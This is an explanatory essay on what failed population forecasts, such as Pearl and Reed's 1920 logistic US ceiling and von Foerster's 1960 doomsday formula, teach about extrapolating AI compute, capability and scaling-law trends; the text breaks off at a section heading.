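# What failed population forecasts teach about extrapolating AI trends

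## Growth curves and the trends they are fitted to

Trend extrapolation means fitting a curve to past measurements and extending it to predict future values. People have done this with population figures for more than two hundred years. AI researchers now do it with the computing power and data that go into AI models, and with the models' capability scores. In both fields, the hard question is when a good fit to past data is a reason to trust the forecast.

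In 1920, Raymond Pearl and Lowell Reed, two scientists at Johns Hopkins University, forecast a limit to the US population. They opened their paper with a warning, reprinted in *Using Original Sources to Teach the Logistic Equation* (Shulman, 1997), that curve fitting gives an exact description of past changes but cannot by itself demonstrate the law that causes them. A forecaster therefore also needs some account of the cause. Three simple equations cover most of the accounts that people have tried.

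### Three growth equations

In each equation, N is the population size, t is time, and dN/dt is the rate at which N changes, for instance in people per year.

Exponential growth follows dN/dt = rN, where N is the population and r is a constant growth rate. The population grows by the same fraction every year, so its doubling time is constant at about 0.69/r, or 35 years at 2 percent a year. Thomas Robert Malthus, an English clergyman, made this pattern famous in 1798 when he adopted the rule, based on American experience, that an unchecked population doubles every 25 years. The United States grew at roughly that rate for half a century, from 3.9 million people in the 1790 census to 17.1 million in the 1840 census, a factor of about 2.1 every 25 years.

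The logistic curve follows dN/dt = rN(1 − N/K). K is the ceiling, or carrying capacity in ecology, and r is now the growth rate when N is tiny compared with K. The term in brackets slows growth as N rises. It is close to 1 when the population is small, one half when N is half of K, and zero at the ceiling. Yearly additions peak at the halfway mark, the inflection point. The Belgian mathematician Pierre-François Verhulst published this equation in 1838 and later named it. He reasoned that growth must slow once people have occupied all the good land, and he acknowledged that he had chosen the simplest of endless possible formulas for the slowdown.

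Hyperbolic growth follows dN/dt = aN², where a is a constant. The percentage growth rate is aN, so it rises in proportion to the population. The usual reasoning is that more people produce more inventions, which let the population grow faster. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time. If N₀ is the starting size, the solution is N = N₀/(1 − aN₀t), which reaches infinity at t = 1/(aN₀). The pattern is easiest to see in a plot of 1/N, such as the one in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* (2025), because under hyperbolic growth 1/N falls in a straight line to zero.

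Suppose all three curves start at 100 and at first grow by 2 percent a year, and the logistic curve has a ceiling of 1,000.

| Year | Exponential | Logistic | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 5 | 111 | 110 | 111 |
| 10 | 122 | 122 | 125 |
| 20 | 149 | 148 | 167 |
| 30 | 182 | 178 | 250 |
| 40 | 223 | 213 | 500 |
| 50 | 272 | 252 | infinite |
| 100 | 739 | 506 | – |
| 200 | 5,460 | 904 | – |

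After ten years the largest gap between the curves is under 3 percent, which an ordinary counting error could hide. By year 20 the hyperbolic curve can be told apart from the other two. The exponential and the logistic stay within 3 percent of each other for thirty years, even though only the logistic has a ceiling. The British statistician Udny Yule said in a 1925 address, which Shulman also reprints, that the early part of a logistic is practically the same as an exponential.

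Early data hold even less information about where the ceiling lies. If K is 2,000 instead of 1,000, with the same initial growth rate of 2 percent, the logistic figure for year 20 still rounds to 148. Yule did offer one usable test. The percentage growth rate on a logistic curve falls from the start, so a population whose percentage growth rate is steadily rising cannot be on a simple logistic curve. He suggested that it may be moving from a slow logistic to a faster one, as when a farming country starts to industrialize.

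### How official projections work

Most official population projections use the cohort-component method, as Bongaarts notes in *Population Forecasts*. This method carries each age group forward separately and doesn't extend any of these curves. Frank Notestein of Princeton made the first modern global projection of this kind in 1945, according to *Dimensions of global population projections*. The United Nations has used the method for its country projections since 1963.

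Suppose a country has 100,000 women aged 29 on 1 January. If 999 in every 1,000 survive the year, 99,900 of them reach 30. If 500 more women of that age arrive than leave, the country starts the next year with 100,400 women aged 30. At 100 births per 1,000 women, the group also has about 10,000 babies during the year, who join the babies born to women of other ages in the new youngest cohort. The demographer does the same for every age and both sexes, then repeats the process for the following year. *Data on the demographic forecast of the Kazakhstan population* handles survival in the same way, multiplying the size of each age group by the proportion expected to live through the year to get the next year's group one year older.

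Forecasting by age group captures differences that a curve fitted to the total population misses. Two countries of equal size will grow differently if one has many more teenagers, because those teenagers will have children, even if each has fewer than her mother did. Demographers call this population momentum, and no equation in total population N alone can represent it.

Next year's population is this year's plus births, minus deaths, plus net migration. This is true by definition, so the errors come from the assumed rates. The methodology report for the United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* (2024) describes this method as incomplete on its own, because somebody has to project fertility, mortality and migration first.

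### The AI quantities that people extrapolate

Training compute is the total number of calculations used to train an AI model. *Trends in AI*, a dashboard from the research organization Epoch AI, puts its growth for leading language models at about fivefold a year since 2020. It has grown because companies run more chips side by side, train for longer, and use better chips. Malthus expected unchecked population to grow exponentially because more people have more children. Training compute doesn't reproduce itself this way, so its growth stays exponential only as long as companies keep deciding to spend more or find ways to get more from each dollar.

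Training data is the text and other material a model learns from. Developers count text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A forecaster has to distinguish the amount of data one model trains on from the amount that exists. The amount used can grow much faster than the amount that exists, but only until the two are equal.

Capability is harder to quantify, and two measures dominate. One is the time horizon, developed by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. foxphilip's *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* explains how it is calculated. Researchers time human experts on a range of tasks, estimate how a model's chance of success depends on the human time a task takes, and find the task length at which that chance crosses a threshold, usually 50 percent. A time horizon of two hours means that the model completes half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours,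 though the model may need only minutes. The measure is limited by the length of the tasks. Most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less, as METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) acknowledges, so METR had to build longer ones as models improved.

The other measure is the Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI. Benchmarks, the standard tests for AI models, tend to top out within one to three years, according to Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI*, so no single test can track progress for long. The index stitches 41 of them together, using models that have taken several tests to work out which tests are harder. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) set out the approach, and Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the current formula:

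expected score = 1/(1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α sets how steeply scores rise as capability passes difficulty. When C equals D, the model should score 50 percent.

This is another logistic curve, with capability on the horizontal axis instead of time. Its ceiling is 100 percent, the highest possible score. Scores that flatten near the top of a benchmark are therefore evidence that the test has run out of hard questions, not that the models have stopped improving. The capability index has no maximum. Its fit uses only benchmark scores, with no assumption about release dates or compute, so a steady rise over time is a finding, not a result of how the index was built.

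Demographers count people, but a point on the ECI has no meaning by itself. Epoch set the scale by placing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, a gain of 5 points corresponded roughly to one doubling of the time horizon when the index came out, so straight-line progress on the index would be exponential on the other measure. Epoch holds that changes in slope still indicate that progress has sped up or slowed down. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, doubts even this. It argues that modelling assumptions dictate the spacing of the points, and that a speed-up both measures recorded in 2024 could come from a flaw they share. The time horizon has a somewhat firmer unit, because hours of human work exist outside the statistical model. Still, describing AI progress as "exponential" or "linear"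 means little unless the scale is named.

### Scaling laws and trends over time

Some AI forecasts rest on a scaling law, a fitted formula that relates a model's prediction error to its training compute, its size and the amount of data it was trained on. For a language model, the error measures how badly it predicts the next token in a text. A simple version that uses only compute is L = E + A/C^α, where L is the error, C is training compute, E is the error that would remain with unlimited compute, and A and α are constants that researchers estimate from training runs of different sizes. If α were 0.05, using ten times as much compute would reduce the part of the error above E by about 11 percent.

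That formula contains no date, so a forecaster who uses a scaling law to make a prediction about 2030 must also forecast how much compute developers will be using by then. A tenfold increase in compute takes about 17 months if compute grows fivefold a year, and 40 months if it doubles each year. A slowdown from the first rate to the second would cut the yearly improvement by more than half, even if the scaling law still held as well as before. Someone who had only plotted error against time would see the trend bend but not know why.

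The scaling law is roughly like the bookkeeping in a population projection, in that forecasters use it to work out what follows from inputs that must be forecast separately. It is weaker than the bookkeeping because it is itself a fitted curve, whereas births minus deaths is true by definition. Pearl and Reed's warning therefore applies when the law is used beyond the range of the training runs it was fitted to. The law also predicts error on text, but not how much useful ability a given drop in error brings.

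A calendar trend can bend upward too. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* finds that progress on several capability measures sped up around when reasoning models arrived in 2024. These models work through a problem at length before they answer. A trend line drawn in 2023 would not have predicted the acceleration. Epoch cautions that the gain may be smaller on tasks where answers are hard to check.

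### Four ways a forecast can fail

Population forecasts have gone wrong in at least four ways, and the differences matter because guarding against one error can cause another. For example, a forecaster who adds a ceiling to a growth curve to avoid missing a slowdown may well set it too low.

A forecast misses a slowdown when it extends a growth rate past the point where the cause of the growth weakens. Malthus's 25-year doubling would have taken Great Britain from 7 million people to 112 million in a century. The population in 1900 was about 35 million, according to Nautilus' *Will the Earth Ever Fill Up?* (2015). Malthus used the larger figure to illustrate growth without checks, and he expected checks. A reader who took it for a forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about three.

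Verhulst made the opposite mistake and announced a ceiling too early. He fitted his logistic curve to Belgium and got a maximum of 6.6 million people. He distrusted the result, tried a different formula for the slowdown, and got 9.4 million. Both curves matched the past record, but by 2015 Belgium had 11 million inhabitants. The mathematician Joel Cohen, cited in Nautilus, attributed such errors to treating the ceiling, K, as a constant when people can raise or lower it by what they invent and what they use up. According to *Verhulst-type equation and the universal pattern for global population growth*, Pearl and Reed suggested that a population may pass through a series of logistic curves, moving on to a higher ceiling well before it reaches the old one, so that no plateau ever appears in the data.

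Forecasters also go wrong by predicting that a declining quantity will level off at a floor, which it then falls below. Birth rates are the main example. In the summary volume of its 2024 projections, the United Nations raised the chance that world population will peak within this century to 80 percent, from around 30 percent a decade earlier, because fertility in some of the most populous countries had fallen faster than expected. The floor E in a scaling law is the same kind of assumption, since researchers infer it from models that have not reached it.

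Finally, a forecaster can trust a feedback loop that breaks. A 1960 calculation that put infinite population in 2026 was based on hyperbolic growth, which requires that more people produce more resources and that more resources make the population grow still faster. Once people with more resources no longer have more surviving children, the percentage growth rate stops rising with population and the equation no longer applies, however well it matched earlier centuries. Forecasts in which AI systems speed up the research that produces better AI systems depend on a loop with the same structure.

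## The 1920 logistic forecast of a US population limit

Statisticians in the 1910s often needed population figures for years without a census. They had to divide deaths by population to calculate a death rate, but the US took a census only every ten years. Census offices estimated the population between censuses by assuming that it grew by either a constant number or a constant percentage each year. Pearl and Reed thought both methods were grossly inaccurate over long periods, so they looked for one equation that would cover the whole American record.

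They also hoped to learn something about the future from it. In a passage that Shulman reprints, they wrote that it would be presumptuous to predict the population a thousand years ahead with any accuracy, but that a real law of growth should give a rough figure even for then, barring a "cataclysmic alteration of circumstances." The US population passed their limit in less than fifty years.

### Fitting the curve

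Pearl and Reed assumed that the yearly increase in a limited area is proportional to both the existing population and the area's unused capacity to support more people. They then required the growth curve to rise continuously from zero towards a fixed upper limit, with one inflection point. Because they had already assumed that a limit existed, they could use the census figures only to estimate how high it was.

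Without knowing of Verhulst's work, they arrived at his logistic equation. Pearl, Reed and Kish (1940), in *The Logistic Curve and the Census Count of 1940*, gave it in this form:

y = 197.27/(1 + 67.32e^(−0.0313x))

Here y is the population in millions and x is the number of years since 1780. The ceiling is 197.27 million, the initial growth rate is about 3.1 percent a year, and the constant 67.32 sets the timing. The inflection point is at half the ceiling, 98.6 million people, which the population reaches when 67.32e^(−0.0313x) equals 1. That happens about 134 years after 1780, in 1914, four years after the last census Pearl and Reed used.

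An equation with three constants can be fitted to any three suitable points, and this one passes exactly through the counts for 1790, 1850 and 1910. The other ten censuses are a better test, and the largest error among them is 1.0 million people, in 1860, when the census counted 31.4 million. That is impressive for a single smooth curve across 120 years that included a civil war and several waves of immigration.

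### The forecast against later censuses

The table compares the 1920 curve with later census counts. The counts up to 1940 are the ones Pearl and colleagues used. The later ones come from a list of census totals at Middlebury College and include Alaska and Hawaii, which make up less than 1 percent of the total.

| Year | 1920 curve (millions) | Census (millions) | Error of the curve |
|---|---|---|---|
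| 1920 | 107.4 | 105.7 | +1.6% |
| 1930 | 122.4 | 122.8 | −0.3% |
| 1940 | 136.3 | 131.4 | +3.7% |
| 1950 | 148.7 | 151.3 | −1.7% |
| 1960 | 159.2 | 179.3 | −11% |
| 1970 | 167.9 | 203.2 | −17% |
| 2000 | 184.7 | 281.4 | −34% |
| 2020 | 190.3 | 331.5 | −43% |

Pearl and Reed's logistic forecast was very good for thirty years. It was also more accurate than simply extending the earlier growth rate. In an August 1960 talk, *Implications of Prospective United States Population Growth in the 1960s*, Joseph Davis calculated that the country would have had more than 600 million people by 1960 if it had kept growing at its 1790 to 1860 rate. Pearl and Reed were right that growth was slowing, but the population passed their ceiling in the late 1960s and was 68 percent above it by 2020.

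Pearl and Reed checked their forecast in 1930, and again with Kish in 1940. The 1940 miss was the largest so far, though they thought it might be no bigger than the error in the census. They had always said that a population would stay on its curve only if there was no serious change in climatic, geological, biological, economic or social conditions, and they had promised to fit a new curve if those conditions changed. They could not tell whether the 1940 miss was temporary or the start of a new trend, but partly to keep their promise, they fitted a new curve to all sixteen censuses from 1790 to 1940.

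The new curve had a ceiling of 184 million, 13 million lower than the old curve's. It fitted the past better, with a typical error of 0.88 million people against 1.37 million for the old curve, but its forecast was worse. It predicted 143.8 million for 1950, which was 5 percent too low, and the population passed the new ceiling in about 1962. The extra data included the slump in growth of the 1930s, which lowered the fitted ceiling. Pearl and his colleagues declined to say which curve would do better in 1950 and hoped to report on it then, but Pearl died five days before the paper came out.

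Pearl and Reed reasonably made their forecast conditional on unchanged circumstances, since no curve could predict a war or an epidemic. But economic and social changes are among the main causes of population change, and their method didn't measure any of them. They could learn that conditions had changed only after the forecast had failed, when a census count departed from the curve.

### What the fixed ceiling left out

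The ceiling rested on the idea that a fixed area of land can support only so many people. This must be true at extreme densities, and according to Nautilus, Pearl called 4,000 people per square mile across the United States "manifestly ridiculous". But the predicted limit of 197 million people would be only about 66 per square mile. Limited land gives no reason to expect a ceiling that low, and the figure came entirely from the shape of the curve.

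Pearl and Reed wrote that settlers in an empty country have many children and urge friends abroad to join them, and that these forces weaken as the country fills up. Their equation, however, combines births, deaths and migration into a single slowing effect that depends only on the current population. It has no variable for farm output, immigration law or the age at which people marry, although each of these can change while the population stays the same size.

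All of them changed. World grain production rose from 400 million tons in 1900 to 1.9 billion in 2000, faster than the population grew. Americans also began to marry younger, which contributed to the baby boom. Davis reports that 51 percent of women aged 20 to 24 were married in 1940 and 70 percent in 1959. He concluded in 1960 that the curve's future course was "wholly unbelievable" because its most basic assumption had become untenable.

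Pearl's limits for world population also proved too low. In the 1920s he estimated a limit of 2 billion people, which the world had passed by 1930. He later fitted another logistic curve to three centuries of population estimates. Time's *Flattened Population* reported that this curve would level off at 2.6 billion in about 160 years. The world had roughly 2.1 billion people at the time, and it passed 2.6 billion in the early 1950s.

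*Time* listed contraception and later marriage among the reasons for the expected levelling. Both are plausible causes of slower growth, but neither appeared in the equation, so they did not help determine the limit. *Ecology of the Anthropocene signals hope for consciously managing the planetary ecosystem* points out that world population figures of the time did not fit a logistic curve. In 1995, Joel Cohen collected dozens of published estimates of the limit on human population, which ranged from under 1 billion to over 1 trillion.

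### Why early data do not fix the ceiling

The American censuses show how loosely early counts fix a ceiling, even for a population that really does follow a logistic curve. Three evenly spaced counts N₀, N₁ and N₂ are enough to determine a logistic curve, and *A non-singular fractional-order logistic growth model with multi-scaling effects*, a paper on Bangladesh's population, gives a formula for the ceiling that can be rearranged as:

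K = [N₁²(N₀ + N₂) − 2N₀N₁N₂]/(N₁² − N₀N₂)

A logistic curve fitted to the US census counts for 1790, 1850 and 1910 gives Pearl and Reed's population limit of 197 million. Fitted to the counts for 1790, 1820 and 1850, it gives 431 million. That second limit would fall to 219 million if the 1820 count were 1 percent higher, and there would be no finite limit if the count were 1 percent lower. The recorded counts for 1800, 1830 and 1860 also give no finite limit.

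The problem is the denominator, which is zero on an exact exponential curve because N₁² equals N₀N₂. An early logistic is almost exponential, so its denominator is a small difference between two similar numbers. For 1790, 1820 and 1850, N₁² is 92.9 and N₀N₂ is 91.1, and a tiny counting error can double the difference or eliminate it. Collecting more early data would not help much. Cook's *Trying to fit a logistic curve* found that a few points spread along the whole curve are more useful than many points at one end.

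By 1910 this problem had eased. A 1 percent error in the 1850 count would have moved Pearl and Reed's ceiling only to about 191 or 205 million, so their answer must have looked fairly secure. But it was secure only if population growth followed a logistic curve, whose slowdown mirrors its speed-up. Verhulst had chosen that curve because it was simple.

Suppose instead that the brake depends on the square root of the population's share of the ceiling:

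dN/dt = rN(1 − √(N/K))

This brake starts to slow growth earlier but strengthens more gradually. The equation also has three constants, including the starting population, so it too can be fitted exactly to the 1790, 1850 and 1910 censuses. The resulting ceiling is 416 million people.

| Year | Census (millions) | Logistic | Square-root brake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1790 | 3.9 | 3.9 | 3.9 |
| 1820 | 9.6 | 9.8 | 9.9 |
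| 1850 | 23.2 | 23.2 | 23.2 |
| 1880 | 50.2 | 50.2 | 49.2 |
| 1910 | 92.0 | 92.0 | 92.0 |
| 1940 | 131.4 | 136.3 | 150.1 |
| 1970 | 203.2 | 167.9 | 214.5 |
| 2000 | 281.4 | 184.7 | 274.2 |
| Ceiling | – | 197 | 416 |

Both curves stay within 1.5 million people of every census from 1790 to 1910. The logistic fits slightly better over that period and was still clearly closer to the census in 1940. Yet the square-root curve's limit of 416 million is more than twice the logistic's, and its inflection point falls in 1956 instead of 1914. The square-root curve happens to do well for 2000, but that is no reason to believe in its limit, because the square root, like Verhulst's choice, has no basis in how Americans live.

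Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021), in *Sigmoids behaving badly*, take this further with a brake that has no effect until the population reaches half its ceiling. Two growth curves with this brake, one with a ceiling ten times higher than the other, are identical until the lower one is halfway to its ceiling. Before that point, a forecaster could not tell them apart even with unlimited, error-free data.

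Something similar can happen without an artificial switch. In one simulated epidemic, 10 percent of the people belong to one group and 90 percent to another, with different immunity and incubation periods. Two very different settings produce the same case numbers for 18 days and then diverge sharply. The early cases provide almost no information about the larger group, which determines the total.

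They also found that the errors tend to go in the same direction. Sigmoid fits tend to put the inflection point close to the present and the ceiling at about twice the current level. Pearl and Reed's result fits this pattern, with an inflection point four years after their last census and a ceiling 2.1 times that census's count. Texas A&M's *U.S. Population Data* fitted a logistic to the censuses from 1790 to 2000, ninety more years of data than Pearl and Reed used, and got a ceiling of 442.5 million. That puts the inflection point in the mid-1970s, about sixty years later than theirs.

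Forecasters have repeated the mistake with other subjects. Sandberg and colleagues describe decades of predictions that world oil production was about to peak, though it kept rising. They also cite a logistic forecast from July 2020 of 14 million total COVID-19 infections. By the following year, there had been at least ten times that many cases. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* criticizes a curve fitted to AI capability data in early 2026 for the same reason.

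Knowing the growth rate from other evidence can improve an estimate of the ceiling. Sandberg and colleagues drew five noisy points from the first half of a logistic curve with a ceiling of 1 and repeated this 500 times. The estimated ceiling averaged 0.88 when they also had to estimate the growth rate and 1.04 when they already knew it, though any single estimate could be much further off. They advise usually treating a ceiling estimated before the inflection point as a lower bound. Pearl and Reed's 197 million would have been correct as a lower bound.

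### The quadratic formula that came closer

A much cruder formula, a quadratic with no ceiling, would have come far closer for the year 2000. Like the logistic, it has three constants, so it can pass exactly through the counts for 1790, 1850 and 1910. With t as the number of years since 1790 and P as the population in millions, the result is:

P = 3.93 − 0.0916t + 0.00688t²

This formula gives 288 million for 2000, just over 2 percent above the census count of 281.4 million, while Pearl and Reed's curve was off by 34 percent. But it also gives 10.0 billion Americans for the year 3000 and 68 million for 1700. The logistic gives a far more plausible 0.24 million for 1700.

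Under the quadratic, each decade adds about 1.4 million more people than the decade before. No theory of births, deaths or migration implies that rule, and actual growth did not follow it. The population grew by about 9 million in the 1930s, 28 million in the 1950s and 23 million in the 2010s. The formula came close in 2000 because the errors from missing the slump and the boom largely cancelled.

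Nobody could have known in advance that the fitted quadratic would come close in 2000. In 1940 it was 10 percent too high and the logistic was less than 4 percent too high, so anyone choosing between them on their record would have picked the logistic, despite its false ceiling. The quadratic was still not reliable after 2000, and by 2020 its error had doubled to nearly 5 percent because US population growth was slowing while the formula predicted ever larger increases.

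## The 1960 formula that put infinite population in 2026

Pearl and Reed assumed that growth slows as a population fills its territory. Forty years later, in *Doomsday*, published in the journal *Science*, von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960) assumed that human population growth speeds up as numbers rise. They concluded that the population would approach infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026, if it kept growing as it had for two thousand years. That day has passed. DeGeurin (2026) reports in *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* that the world has around 8.3 billion people.

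### Fitting the formula

The three authors worked in the electrical engineering department of the University of Illinois. They accepted that crowding slows population growth in most species, because animals that communicate poorly have to compete for food, but people can form coalitions. They suggested treating humanity as a single player in a game against nature, and thought this player might grow stronger as it gained members. If so, the percentage growth rate should rise with the population.

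They wrote the growth rate as a₀N^(1/k), where N is the population and a₀ and k are constants. Growth then follows dN/dt = a₀N^(1 + 1/k), which is the hyperbolic equation dN/dt = aN² when k equals 1. The solution is:

N = C/(t₀ − t)^k

Here t is the calendar year, C is another constant, and t₀ is the date at which the population becomes infinite.

To estimate the constants, the authors searched for published figures on world population and dropped any that seemed to copy another. That left 24, running from the time of Christ almost to 1958. With N in billions, the best fit was:

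N = 179/(2026.87 − t)^0.99

The curve typically missed the estimates by about 7 percent. Its doubling time is always about half the time left until t₀, so it was 34 years in 1960. On this curve, the population would have been doubling every five years by 2016 and every six months by the end of 2025, as Shendruk (2026) notes in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*.

The 1960 paper gave the date a margin of error of plus or minus 5.5 years. It also calculated that Charlemagne could have used the formula to predict the date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. The margin covers only the scatter of the estimates around the curve and assumes the formula is correct, so its narrowing as data accumulate doesn't show that the forecast became more certain.

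The date of infinite population was about as hard to estimate as Pearl and Reed's ceiling, because a small change in the exponent moves the date by decades. The web article *End of the world in 2026?* finds that an exponent of 1.17 and a date near 2100 also fit reasonably well. *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* reports that the physicists Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette, using data up to 2000, got an exponent of 0.88 when they set the date at 2030 and 1.14 when they set it at 2050.

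### What was a joke and what was serious

The exact date, 13 November, was a joke. It was von Foerster's birthday, and although the fitted value of 2026.87 does fall in mid-November, a margin of 5.5 years is too wide to identify a day. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen made both points to Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*.

The authors also ran the formula backwards for fun, which put the first human being 200 billion years ago, about eight times the age astronomers then gave the universe. Their best-known line, that our great-great-grandchildren would not starve but would be "squeezed to death", is similarly playful.

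They argued seriously for birth control and wanted a "peoplo-stat", a control mechanism that would hold the population steady as a thermostat holds a temperature. They thought keeping the population at a chosen level mattered more than which level was chosen. In 1960 this meant cutting the birth rate by about half, to an average of just over two children per family, and they expected the task to get harder with every year of delay.

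Luis Rocha, who discussed the paper with von Foerster, describes the formula as a tongue-in-cheek way to argue that people should act before the planet's limits constrain them. In *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster’s “doomsday” equation*, Rocha (2026) adds that von Foerster expected a complex system to regulate itself and so depart from the extrapolated trend. The 1960 paper, however, calls a control mechanism extraordinarily difficult to establish and urges people not to wait for an outside force.

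The premise seems to have been meant seriously too. The paper concluded "with considerable confidence" that technology would keep pace with population for at least three more generations. That has mostly been true of food so far.

### The argument in *Science* and the later record

*Science* printed two batches of letters in 1961 (listed with the later exchanges in Umpleby's *Papers on World Population*). The demographer Ansley Coale was among the critics, according to Sciencing's *How A 1960's Physicist Predicted The World Is Going To End*. Demographers objected that the formula was suspiciously simple, had no proper model behind it and led to an outlandish conclusion (Drozd-Rzoska, Sojecka and Rzoska, 2025, *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene*).

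The formula had to fail before 2026. Countries have rarely recorded much more than 50 births a year per 1,000 people, so even a world without deaths could hardly grow faster than 5 percent a year. The formula's growth rate in year t is 0.99/(2026.87 − t), which reaches 5 percent in 2007 and exceeds 15 percent in 2020.

Von Foerster and his co-authors replied in April 1962 with "'Projections' versus 'Forecasts' in Human Population Studies". A projection works out what follows from stated assumptions and can be correct even if they never come true, while a forecast is a claim about what will happen. The subtitle of the 1960 paper is a projection because it includes the condition "if it grows as it has grown". Elsewhere, the authors wrote that they could "predict doomsday within approximately 10 years", and their confidence about technology was also a forecast, so the distinction defends the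 subtitle better than it defends the whole article.

The table sets the formula's mid-year values against the UN's estimates, which come from its 2024 revision.

| Year | Formula (billions) | UN estimate (billions) | Error of the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.81 | 3.02 | −7% |
| 1975 | 3.62 | 4.07 | −11% |
| 2000 | 7.01 | 6.17 | +14% |
| 2020 | 28.6 | 7.89 | +263% |
| November 2026 | infinite | about 8.3 | – |

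For three decades the formula underestimated the world's population. When James Serrin revisited it in *Science* in 1975, in "Is Doomsday on Target?", the population was well above the formula's figure. Stuart Umpleby's 1987 follow-up was titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". The historian Alan MacEachern told Gibbs that the formula's accuracy began to falter only around 1993, halfway to the supposed doomsday. By mid-1997 the formula gave 6.3 billion people, while Discover's *End of the Population Explosion?* (1997) put the population at 5.8 billion.

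The growth rate had departed from the formula much earlier. It peaked at 2.1 percent a year in 1968 and has since fallen by half, according to David Roodman's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), written for the grant-making organization Open Philanthropy. The formula predicted only 1.7 percent for 1968, so the population was then growing faster than predicted. By 1987 the formula required 2.5 percent, a rate the world had never reached. But the population that year was about 5 billion, compared with the formula's 4.7 billion, so the totals alone would have suggested that the formula was, if anything, too low.

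The lead built up in the 1960s took about 25 years to disappear. Following Udny Yule's 1925 advice to watch the percentage growth rate would have exposed the problem sooner, because that rate can never fall on a hyperbolic curve.

### How more people could speed up growth

The coalition argument gave a reason for growth to accelerate, but it lacked a mechanism by which extra people sped it up. The economist Michael Kremer supplied one in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993), building on work by the demographer Ronald Lee and using population figures that went back a million years.

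In Kremer's basic model, people grow food on a fixed amount of land, and total output is AN^α, where A is the level of technology and N is the population. Because α is between 0 and 1, each extra worker adds less food than the one before. Food per person is then A/N^(1−α).

The next step comes from Malthus. If food per person rises above the subsistence level s, more children survive and the population grows until food per person is back at s. Technology therefore determines how many people there are:

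N = (A/s)^(1/(1−α))

If α is one half, doubling A lets the same land support four times as many people, because the additional people also work the land.

Finally, suppose that everyone has the same chance of coming up with a useful idea and that everyone else can copy it. A million farmers need far more ploughs than a thousand do, but somebody has to invent the plough only once. Technology then grows at the rate gN, where g is a constant, and the population equation turns this into:

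dN/dt = (g/(1−α))N²

This is the hyperbolic equation again, and the loop behind it runs from people to inventions to food and back to people.

Kremer also looked for evidence in differences between regions. Rising seas at the end of the last ice age cut the Americas, Australia and Tasmania off from Eurasia and Africa, so each region had to rely on its own inventors. By about 1500, the larger regions generally had more advanced technology and denser populations, as the model implies. This is better evidence of a cause than another fitted curve. But there are only a few such regions, and they also differ in climate and in the plants and animals available for farming.

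The loop doesn't depend on everybody living at subsistence level. In *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, the physicist Victor Yakovenko makes the growth rate of the population proportional to accumulated knowledge and technology, and the growth rate of that knowledge proportional to the population. Combining the two equations gives dN/dt = N/T + N²/C, where T and C are constants. The first term dominates when the population is small, so growth starts out almost exponential and becomes hyperbolic only once the population is large enough.

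### Roodman's statistical version

These equations describe smooth growth, but plagues, wars and the fall of empires have disrupted growth throughout history. Roodman therefore built a model in which random shocks push growth up or down and affect everything that follows. He fitted it to gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year, because he considered output a better guide than population to a society's capacity to innovate. His series starts in 10,000 BCE at about $1.6 billion, with 4 million people living on the equivalent of $400 a year each, and ends in 2019 at about $74 trillion.

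He simulated 10,000 alternative histories from the same starting point. Actual output stayed mostly between the 40th and 60th percentiles of these simulations, a very good fit. He then ran the model forward from 2019. Half of the simulated futures reached infinite output by 2047, with a 95 percent range of 2031 to 2063, and almost none avoided it.

Adding randomness did not remove the infinity, because feedback causes it. Roodman illustrates this with an economy that has one unit each of labor, capital, skills and technology and produces one unit of output. Over a generation, it reinvests enough to double all four inputs. Doubling labor, capital and skills doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, to 4 units. The economy then has four times as much to reinvest, so it adds 4 units to each input instead of 1, raising each from 2 to 6. Output rises ninefold, to 36. If technology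 instead improved at a fixed rate regardless of output, as in the standard growth model of the economist Robert Solow, the acceleration would not have to continue.

Roodman also tested the model by fitting it only to the data before a given date and comparing the next figure with its prediction. Output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was above the 90th percentile of the model's predictions, while the four figures since 1990 were all low relative to them. A correct model would miss in both directions at random, so these runs of errors count against it, even though its overall fit is excellent.

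He concludes that growth in recent decades has been slower and steadier than earlier history would suggest, but he can't say whether the slowdown is permanent. He takes the infinity as a sign of instability. When he added natural resources that the economy could use up, the simulated explosion turned into a collapse. He considers AI the most plausible cause of any future acceleration in growth.

### Where the loop broke

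The loop broke at the step from food to people, when higher incomes stopped leading to more surviving children. For most of history, better farming eventually led to more people and did little for living standards. Roodman writes that over the last century or so, women in most of the world have had fewer children while living standards have risen.

World population growth did not slow immediately, because medicine and sanitation were cutting death rates while birth rates in many countries stayed high. From the late 1960s, birth rates fell faster than death rates. Cohen told Gibbs that von Foerster "didn't allow for the possibility that people might choose to have fewer children". Von Foerster had asked people to do so, but his formula had no term for it.

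In Kremer's equations, if the population levels off after the break, gN becomes constant, so technology grows exponentially instead of hyperbolically. The gains go into higher income per person. People can still invent things and inventions can still raise output, but growth doesn't explode because higher output no longer increases the population. This would help explain the steadier economic growth since 1990, although new ideas may also be getting harder to find.

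The 1960 formula fitted nineteen centuries of estimates and then failed within a few decades. Most people lived close to subsistence for nearly all of that time. The data therefore contained little information about how many children people would have if they became rich, and more centuries of the same kind of data would not have helped.

Some relevant evidence existed in 1960. Birth rates in Western Europe and North America had fallen a long way since the nineteenth century as incomes rose, even allowing for the baby boom. Von Foerster and colleagues used world totals partly because these smooth out local fluctuations and migration. That was a sensible way to get a cleaner curve, but it also hid the countries where the link between income and births had already weakened. They would have had to examine births and deaths separately, country by country, to see that weakening.

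### When the hyperbolic phase began

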